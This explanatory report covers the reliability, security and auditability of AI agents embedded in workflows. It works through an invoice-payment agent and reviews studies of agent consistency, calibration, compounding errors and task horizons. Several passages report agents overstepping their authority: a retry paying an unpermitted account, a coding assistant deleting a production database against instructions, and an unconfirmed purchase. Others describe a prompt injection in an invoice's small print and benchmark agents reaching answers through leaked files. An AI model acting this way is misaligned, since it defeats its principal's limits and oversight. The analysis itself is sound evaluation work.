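# Reliability, security and auditability of AI agents that act inside larger workflows

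## Agents inside workflows, and three questions about them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop and acts through tools. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Organisations increasingly place agents inside workflows, which are chains of steps carried out by people, programs and agents, where each step's output feeds later ones. An agent in a workflow may edit files, query databases, run experiments or send money, often without anyone looking at the individual steps. How much of this work people can sensibly hand over depends on the agent's reliability, security and auditability.

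### How the loop works

A language model by itself only produces text, so another program has to carry out actions such as opening a file or making a payment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The surrounding program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the format each one expects, a description of the working environment, and the user's request. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this query on the supplier database". If it returns a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single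 request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Codex sends the whole history of the job with every request, so the prompt grows at each step. When the prompt nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which the model uses from then on.

Engineers call the surrounding program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the program that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the job is stored, when checks run and when the work may stop. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some researchers use "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs them, but the distinction blurs in practice and there is no agreed definition. When an agent makes a payment, the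 model proposes it and the harness carries it out, so any test of an agent tests both together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run.

### Neither a chatbot nor an ordinary program

An agent's tool calls have side effects, which are changes to the world outside the agent, such as a deleted file or a sent payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used agents, explains that chatbots often do damage when a person acts on their output, for example by deploying malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can do the damage directly.

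Conventional software has side effects too, and companies have let it pay bills for decades. But a programmer wrote out every branch of that software in advance, and someone can read the code to see what it will do with a given input. An agent's sequence of actions is determined only as it runs and can differ between runs of the same task, so an agent that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow. People want this flexibility from an agent. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if it could handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks, and a program with every branch fixed in advance can do neither.

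The most familiar case is software development, where an agent takes a bug report, reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and merges the change into the version that customers use. If the change is bad, the next automated step may ship it before a person reads it.

In research, an agent may write the code for an experiment, run it on rented machines, choose which results to report and draft the paper. Staufer and colleagues note that agents have already begun to write papers that pass peer review, so an error in such a run can enter the literature that others build on.

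Use of these agents is growing, but unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey had 1,719 respondents from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Their answers are self-reports, and "scaling" does not specify how much the agents are allowed to do.

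*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting models to tools. Over the 16 months to February 2026, "action" tools, which let an agent change something, rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool usage. Most action tools perform medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions. The study covers only public tools, so it excludes any payment tool that a company built for itself.

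### The invoice agent

For example, a company might receive about 1,000 supplier invoices a month by email and have an agent pay them. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the company's database and issues the payment. This takes about 20 steps per invoice, or about 20,000 a month. The company is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The company's written instructions set out the agent's authority, the actions the principal has permitted. The agent may pay an invoice of up to €10,000 if it matches a purchase order and the payment goes to the bank account in the supplier file. It sends all other invoices to a clerk.

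The agent's credentials allow much more than that. Its bank login has no €10,000 ceiling and accepts any account number, and its database login can edit every supplier record. At this point, only the wording of the instructions limits the agent to what it is permitted to do.

Now an invoice for €4,200 arrives from a firm that sells office chairs.

| Stage | Steps | Where the material comes from | Can the company undo it? |
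|---|---|---|---|
| Open the email and its attachment | 3 | Outsiders: anybody who knows the address | Nothing has changed yet |
| Look up the supplier and the purchase order | 5 | Company staff, but the supplier provided its own name and bank details | Nothing has changed yet |
| Check for delivery and for an earlier payment | 4 | Company staff, plus delivery notes that carriers typed in | Nothing has changed yet |
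| Compare amounts and account numbers; pay or refer to a clerk | 3 | All of the above, now side by side in the prompt | Yes |
| Create the payment and submit it to the bank | 2 | The model's own earlier output | Only the draft; after settlement, recovery depends on the recipient and the banks |
| Update the ledger, notify the supplier, file the invoice | 3 | The model's own earlier output | Ledger and filing yes, the sent email no |

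Outside material is also present in the rows after the first. The text of the attachment remains in the prompt while the model looks up the supplier and prepares the payment, and the company's own database contains words and numbers that outsiders supplied. The irreversible steps come near the end and depend on the results of about fifteen earlier steps.

### One wrong payment

Suppose the €4,200 goes to the account printed on the invoice, which is different from the one in the supplier file and does not belong to the chair firm. At least three different sequences of events could have led to this.

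In one of them, the chair firm used an old invoice template that still listed a former parent company's account number. The prompt contained both this number and the correct one, and the model copied the wrong one into the payment. It might well have chosen correctly on another run.

Or a fraudster sent the invoice, and small print in the attachment said that the supplier's bank details had changed and that the payment system must use the new ones. The model treated this text as an instruction from the company. Security researchers call such text a prompt injection.

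Or the agent first paid the correct account, the one on file, and the bank returned the money because the chair firm had closed that account. The agent then tried again with the number from the invoice (the old template again). It found a way to finish the job that the company had never permitted, though nobody had attacked it and it had copied nothing by mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites comparable actions by real agents. A Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

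The bank's entry for the €4,200 and the agent's closing message, "Invoice paid", look the same in all three histories. Running the agent again on the same email would show little, because its behaviour varies between runs and the database has since changed. Even finding the fraudster's small print would not prove that it caused the payment, since the model might have picked the wrong number anyway. Telling the histories apart requires a record of what the agent read, what it requested and what came back.

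The company needs to tell these failures apart because the repairs differ. A copying slip calls for better checks, a planted instruction calls for defences against whoever planted it, and the retry calls for tighter limits on what the agent may do when it gets stuck. These differences lead to three questions about any agent in a workflow. Does it work dependably when nobody is interfering with it? Does it hold up against people who are? Can anyone find out afterwards what it did, on whose authority and on what inputs? The retry is hard to place under either of the first two questions. It is a dependability problem because no attacker is involved, but its remedy, narrower permissions, is a security measure.

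### An older vocabulary

Engineers were drawing these distinctions long before language models. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gathered them into one scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). Its broadest term is dependability, "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The attributes of dependability include reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences) and integrity (absence of improper alterations to the system). Security combines integrity with confidentiality and availability for authorised actions only.

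The scheme also distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when the service deviates from what it should be. In the first history, the fault is whatever made the model prone to mix up two numbers. The error is the wrong number in the draft payment. The failure occurs when the bank receives the payment, and until then a check can still catch the error before anyone outside notices. Inside a workflow, one component's failure becomes a fault for the next. The ledger now shows the chair supplier as paid, and both the cash forecast and the reply to the supplier's reminder rely on that entry.

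Avižienis and colleagues classify faults partly by objective and intent, and the three histories fit their classes fairly well. The copying slip resembles what they call a nondeliberate fault, or mistake. The small print is a malicious fault from outside, which does harm only if it meets a vulnerability inside the system, here the model's tendency to treat a stranger's text as its principal's. The retry fits their class of deliberate faults without malice, or bad decisions. An example is an operator who breaks a procedure to get past an unforeseen situation without realising what damage may follow. The word "deliberate" was meant for human operators. Applied to an agent, it can only mean that the model selected the rule-breaking action, without implying anything about intentions.

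Some of these terms have since changed meaning. When Rabanser and colleagues measure the "reliability" of agents, they include how bad failures are as well as how often they happen, which is closer to the older "dependability". They count natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so they separate reliability from security in the same way as the first two questions. The 2004 definition of security depends on authorisation and does not require an attacker, so on that reading the retry was also a security failure. The closest earlier term to auditability is the scheme's "accountability", which means that the identity of the person who performed an operation is available and has not been tampered with. With an agent, that identity is of limited use to an investigator, because the log would show the agent's own account as the payer in all three histories.

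Much of dependable computing assumes a specification, a written description of correct behaviour to check the system against, but nobody can write down the right way to handle every email a supplier might send. The basic definitions still largely apply, because Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for and accept that the written specification can itself be faulty. They acknowledge that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. They also treat dependability as a matter of degree, calling a system dependable if its failures are no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable. An organisation can set figures for acceptable frequency and severity without listing every correct output. However, it can't expect to read the code, find the faulty line and prove that the corrected program meets its specification.

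A specification can still be partial, and the 2004 scheme treats a security policy as a partial specification. "Pay only accounts in the supplier file" is a one-line policy that ordinary code can enforce whatever the model outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends this kind of engineering around the model for the sensitive parts of a job. The policy would have stopped the €4,200 payment in all three histories, but it would not have stopped an agent that first used its database login to write the printed number into the supplier file.

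## Reliability: more than an average success rate

Developers usually summarize an agent's test results as accuracy, the share of tasks it completed correctly. A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices needs that figure, but it also needs to know whether the agent would treat the same invoice the same way tomorrow, and whether it still works when a supplier changes its invoice layout or the bank's server is slow. The company also needs to know whether the agent flags doubtful payments, and whether its errors are as minor as misfiling an email or as serious as sending €9,000 to a stranger.

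Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University define an agent's reliability by these four concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the list from older industries. Aviation rules require flight-critical software to respond to the same input in the same way every time, nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. "Safety" here means only that the harm from failures stays within bounds.

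Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply this definition to agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet or what its operating conditions are. They offer their measures as ones people can compute while those questions remain open.

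### Two agents that both average 60 percent

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same invoices, and each gets 60 percent right. The steady agent always handles the same 60 percent correctly and always fails on the rest, which are scans. The erratic agent has a 60 percent chance of handling any invoice correctly, scanned or not.

Two measures separate them. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, and k independent attempts:

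- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all of them do

Testers average each metric, pass@5 and pass^5, over all tasks. The steady agent scores 0.60 on both because repeating a task doesn't change its result. The erratic agent scores about 0.99 on pass@5 and about 0.08 on pass^5.

The right metric depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with a good automatic test can have an agent write a function five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 fairly describes the result. The invoice agent has one attempt at each payment, and a wrong transfer can't be discarded. If the same landlord sends the same bill every month, the company wants every payment to be right, and pass^k measures how likely that is over k payments. The metric first appeared with τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, according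 to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

Rabanser and colleagues use a related score, outcome consistency. They run each task several times, compute (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs, and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With the true probabilities in place of p̂, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

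The steady agent gets a perfect score even on the scans it always gets wrong, because the score measures repeatability, not quality. This consistency is still useful to the company, because it can send all scans to a clerk and let the agent pay the rest. A rule like this wouldn't help with the erratic agent.

In practice a tester sees only a few runs, which tends to make the erratic agent look more consistent than it is. In five attempts at an invoice, it will by chance succeed every time or fail every time in about 9 percent of cases, for a score of 1. It will split four to one in about 34 percent of cases, for a score of 0.36, and three to two in the remaining 58 percent, for a score of 0.04. The average score is about 0.23, almost six times the true value of 0.04. In general, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the probability of success on each run and K is the number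 of runs, so twenty runs would bring this agent's expected score down to about 0.09.

The published formula describes the runs that took place and does not estimate the underlying probability. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in an earlier preprint of the study gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so a four-to-one split counted the same as an even one. Everything below uses the corrected version, which the group presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

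### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It ran each model on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

τ-bench simulates customer service. A second language model plays an airline customer, and the agent has a rulebook and a set of tools for changing bookings or issuing refunds. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the rulebook said it must not cancel, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench. Errors of this kind distort reliability scores too. An agent that solves a task, reports high confidence and then loses the point to a wrong answer key looks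 overconfident.

GAIA's questions take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation, but people answer over 90 percent of them correctly. The study used 165 of the questions. Each has one short correct answer, and scoring software checks for an exact match.

According to the paper, every model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. Results still varied because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how the provider's servers are processing other requests at the time. Higher temperatures sometimes improve accuracy, so the study may overstate the consistency of an agent whose temperature a company has raised for that reason.

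The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and altered data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was and had another model, GPT-4o, search the logs for broken rules. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper on the test software behind the study, reports that running a single benchmark one task at a time could take weeks. This may help explain why developers so often publish the result of a single run.

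The table shows the group's scores for three of the models. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
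| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Share of runs without a violation | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability (excludes safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

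These scores measure a model together with its harness, and the study used only one harness per benchmark. While auditing the GAIA harness, the group found that agents could reach the correct answers through a stored file, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that agents often went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The group closed these routes before producing the final results. The old harness also failed on every Excel task because a software component was missing, and failing the same tasks every time makes an agent look consistent. In December 2025, the group withdrew τ-bench results from a different harness because that harness's worked examples included test tasks, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*.

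### Consistency

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60. This illustrates the study's central finding. The newer model solves many more tasks, but whether it will solve a given task is about as uncertain as before.

GPT-5.2, a real agent, averages 60 percent on τ-bench and looks much more like the steady agent than the erratic one. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives its consistency as 0.795. The τ-bench accuracies of all three models in the table are whole multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs on each of the 26 tasks better than the five runs stated in the paper. If so, GPT-5.2 got the same result all three times on 20 tasks and mixed results on six. The erratic agent would have a consistency of about 0.36 on three runs. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven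 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. Over two years of progress, many tasks went from consistent failure to consistent success, but the number with mixed results hardly changed. With so few tasks, the difference between seven and five could easily be chance.

Haiku's consistency score of 0.84 on GAIA may partly reflect its low accuracy. An agent that gets only 12.9 percent right can't succeed about half the time on many tasks, so the formula can't give it less than 0.55. For an agent at GPT-5.5's 62.8 percent, the minimum is 0.07. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one favours agents that are nearly always wrong or nearly always right. A model that improves from very low to middling accuracy may score lower on consistency for purely arithmetical reasons.

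The same effect complicates another of the group's findings, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. That may be right, but small models also tend to fail more often, and frequent failure by itself raises the consistency score.

The four most accurate agents on GAIA all score 0.83 or 0.84 for consistency, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test. An agent would score 0.84 if, over five runs of each task, it got the same result every time on three quarters of the tasks and four times out of five on the rest. That may be fine for a research assistant whose answers someone reads, but with unattended payments, the result on one invoice in four would depend partly on luck.

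Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result. The study compares each pair of runs by how often each type of action occurs and by how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one sequence of actions into the other. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across the models and take it as a sign of unstable planning. However, part of the gap results from the measures themselves, because reordering the same actions lowers only the order score. Some reordering is also harmless. The invoice agent can look up the delivery note before or after the purchase order, but it has to check for an earlier payment before it sends a new one.

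Cost, time and similar quantities also vary between runs. The study measures their spread relative to the average and converts it into a score that falls as the spread grows. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, so a company that budgets for the average run will often find that a run takes noticeably more or less.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, the researchers divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. They found that most agents cope well with technical faults and changed data formats, and many scores were at or near 1.

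The fault test was milder than its fault rate of 20 percent per call suggests. The faults included timeouts, refused connections and garbled replies, but in the researchers' published code, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 percent chance of recovery. All three retries fail in only about a tenth of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent has to deal with a fault in roughly 2 percent of calls. High scores at that level are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a day when the bank's interface is down. The format test changed field names and wrote "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM", and the researchers acknowledge that real systems change in more disruptive ways.

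Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals but all the information intact. On GAIA, one agent lost none of its accuracy and Claude 3 Haiku lost about a third. Most of the leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, they think, a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to a different web search, and each later step builds on that search. Invoice payment also has a narrow set of valid actions, which is encouraging, but suppliers' emails differ in more ways than the rewritten instructions did.

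A ratio also doesn't show how often the agent succeeded in the first place. Haiku scores a perfect 1.00 for robustness to rewording on τ-bench, though it succeeded in only a fifth of its runs before any rewording.

### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared its ratings with the results in two ways.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weight the gaps by group size and subtract the total from 1. An agent scores 1 if it is right in 80 percent of the cases where it claims 80 percent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Calibration improved more clearly than almost anything else the study measured. Princeton University's *Claude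 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.33 for the 2024 model, against 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and the change on GAIA is about as large.

Discrimination measures how well an agent tells its good results from its bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so an agent that assigns confidence at random scores 0.5. On GAIA, scores have hardly changed. Haiku scores 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.76, while the most accurate agent, with 79.2 percent accuracy, scores only 0.57. On τ-bench, recent models generally score higher than old ones, but GPT-5.5's 0.72 seems to be based on only 16 failed runs.

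An agent can have excellent calibration but no discrimination. Suppose the invoice agent handles 950 of the month's 1,000 invoices correctly and reports 95 percent confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help a clerk who has time to check 100 invoices find the 50 it got wrong. If most of those 50 had received low scores, the clerk could check the lowest-scoring invoices first and find many of the errors.

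The study's overall predictability score would not reveal the problem. It uses the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (with 1 for success and 0 for failure). The agent that always reports 95 percent would score 0.95. An agent that succeeded 79.5 percent of the time on τ-bench and reported exactly that figure after every task would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its confidence ratings for individual tasks were only slightly more informative than its average success rate. Much of the rise in this score over the years therefore comes from higher accuracy.

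The confidence rating is of limited use for the invoice agent because the agent gives it after completing the task, when the money has already been paid. A company would need the rating before the payment step, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether agents are as well calibrated at that point. They chose self-ratings because ordinary customers can obtain them, whereas the internal probabilities that might give better estimates are usually unavailable for the leading commercial models.

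### Safety

The study calculates an agent's safety score by multiplying how often it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the product from 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations in 6.4 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a safety score of 0.962. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.70, so its score is 0.551. GPT-5.5 broke rules about one-tenth as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its violations were nearly as severe on average.

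τ-bench's rules forbid unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who push for exceptions. An agent can break one of these rules in a run that still counts as a success. For example, if it skips the identity check and the caller is the real customer, the database ends up correct, but the same omission could let an impostor through. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

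The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it judged. The researchers list their reliance on a model as judge as a limitation. Their severity weights are also debatable. GPT-4o's instructions call a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 "high" severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the final calculation treats every score up to 8 as medium or low and gives it at most half weight.

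Multiplying frequency by severity also gives one catastrophic run in a hundred (weight 1) the same score as four trivial slips in a hundred (weight 0.25 each). A company would consider a large payment to a fraudster much worse than four misfiled emails. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average.

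A test of this size also provides little evidence about rare events. Even if an agent had completed 78 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still plausibly be almost 4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would be nearly 40 of the company's 1,000 payments a month, which is very far from one failure in a billion flight hours.

### How far reliability lags behind

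The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents range from 16.7 to 80.0 percent in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The group concludes that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

How small the improvement in reliability looks depends on how it is measured. Even an agent that fails most of its tasks scores about 0.7 for reliability, largely because robustness scores start near the maximum, so reliability has less room to rise than accuracy. It may be fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score was closed on each measure. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, 74 percent of that gap was closed for accuracy on τ-bench and 63 percent for reliability. On GAIA, the figures are 57 and 32 percent. Reliability lagged modestly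 on τ-bench's structured airline tasks and considerably more on GAIA's open-ended questions. Two benchmarks can't show which pattern is typical of other work, and the study includes no model released after May 2026.

Equal weights are also a choice, and Rabanser and colleagues invite users to change them. A company using agents for payments might reasonably ignore variation in cost and care a great deal about discrimination. Their argument depends only on the claim that agents with similar accuracy can differ in ways that matter. That would stop being true only near perfect accuracy, where few failures would be left to vary.

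### When variation is welcome

Some work benefits from variety. A marketing team that asks an agent for campaign ideas every week wants new ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues concede that consistency is undesirable in such a tool and advise users to drop or reweight it.

They may be conceding too much, because their own formula for outcome consistency compares only whether runs succeed or fail, not what the answers say. If the team counts a run as successful when it yields at least one idea worth pursuing, an agent that delivers a different good idea every week gets a perfect score. An agent that delivers one in some weeks and nothing usable in others scores poorly, as it should. Variety conflicts instead with trajectory consistency, since an agent that takes the same steps every time may well keep arriving at the same ideas.

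Occasional failures also matter less here, because someone reads the suggestions before anything happens. The team can ask five times and keep the best answer, so pass@5 is a better measure than pass^5. A research agent may need both measures in one job. While it proposes hypotheses, variety helps and a bad suggestion wastes only a minute of reading. Once it runs the chosen experiment and reports the numbers, a second run on the same data should give the same result.

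## How errors build up over many steps

Benchmarks score whole tasks, but an agent completes each task in steps, and a small chance of error at each step adds up. Suppose the invoice agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the invoice. The chance of getting all n steps right is then p^n. With 20 steps at 99.5 percent each, the chance is 0.995^20, or about 0.905, so about 95 of 1,000 invoices a month would go wrong.

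Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this product rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^n = s and solving for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Failed invoices per 1,000 (20 steps each) | Steps at which half of all runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 182 | 69 |
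| 99.5% | 95 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 693 |
| 99.95% | 10 | 1,386 |

When an agent gets about 99 percent of steps right, halving its error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. On a test of single steps, the same improvement, from 99 to 99.5 percent, is a gain of only half a percentage point, so such tests can understate progress on long tasks.

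The rule doesn't show where the errors occur. The overall failure rate would be the same if 19 of the steps never failed and the comparison of account numbers failed 9.5 percent of the time. The company would then do better to fix that step than to look for a slightly better model.

### Errors that get repaired and errors that spread

Agents catch some of their own mistakes. If the invoice agent searches for a supplier under a misspelt name, the database returns nothing and the agent can search again. If it corrected half its errors this way, the effective error rate would be 0.25 percent per step, and about 49 invoices would fail instead of 95. The agent gets no such warning when it enters a wrong account number, because the bank accepts it.

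Some errors make later ones more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

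Accuracy might fall over many steps because the prompt gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the history in the prompt to control how many earlier answers were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, but very large models almost closed that gap. With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue error-filled text with more errors.

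Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This is encouraging because most current agents use such models, but the test task was adding up numbers, which is much simpler than paying invoices. The researchers also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, and describe success on their own task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

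For models that did self-condition, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem, but asking the model to verify its own answers did not fully solve it. A company can easily remove earlier turns by starting each invoice with an empty history, so that a mistake on one is not in the prompt when the agent reads the next.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Step counts are hard to compare across tasks and agents, because one agent may need ten tool calls where another needs forty. The research organisation METR instead measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. They attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes,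 along with better reasoning and tool use.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically has about four people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each model several times per task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent success.

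*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent horizon h is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance of success. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps.

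Under the model, the 50 percent horizon also determines the horizon for every other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long, and the 99 percent horizon is roughly one seventieth as long. An agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99 percent success only on tasks of about four minutes.

METR's measurements show a wider gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons than Ord's constant rate predicts. On its first suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent, where Ord's constant rate would predict 93 minutes. These estimates are rough. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives 109 minutes as the lower end of the model's range at 50 percent. On the newer suite, METR (2026) raised the 50 percent figure to 320 minutes, though a later correction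 lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. A METR researcher has since given 42 minutes at 80 percent, apparently for the same model, which is still much less than a third of the 50 percent horizon.

One possible reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. For example, half of all tasks might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half difficult, with a half-life of one hour. Each task would then have a constant failure rate, but success over the whole mixture would fall to 80 percent at about 40 minutes and to 50 percent at about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. Success would fall quickly at first because of the difficult tasks, then more slowly because the agent would still complete most of the easy ones.

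Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if every task of a given length had the same chance of success and runs were independent, about 60 percent of METR's sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours therefore nearly always completes some five-hour tasks and nearly always fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. Similarly, an agent that processes invoices might pay every typed one and no scanned ones.

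In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate after seeing a more flexible curve fitted to METR's data. In that fit, agents became less likely to fail per minute as a task went on. Ord cites 0.6 as a typical value for the curve's shape, where 1 would mean a constant rate. At 0.6, Opus 4.5's 99 percent horizon on the first suite would shrink from about four minutes to about 15 seconds. Ord adds that another curve fits about equally well and gives 99 percent horizons 20 times as long, so the actual horizons are unknown.

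*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot support Ord's second conclusion either. If the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's type of curve exactly, and so can tasks with rising failure rates. Zhao used the agreement between repeated runs to distinguish these possibilities and found no evidence of a falling rate in any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising rate, which is what compounding errors would produce.

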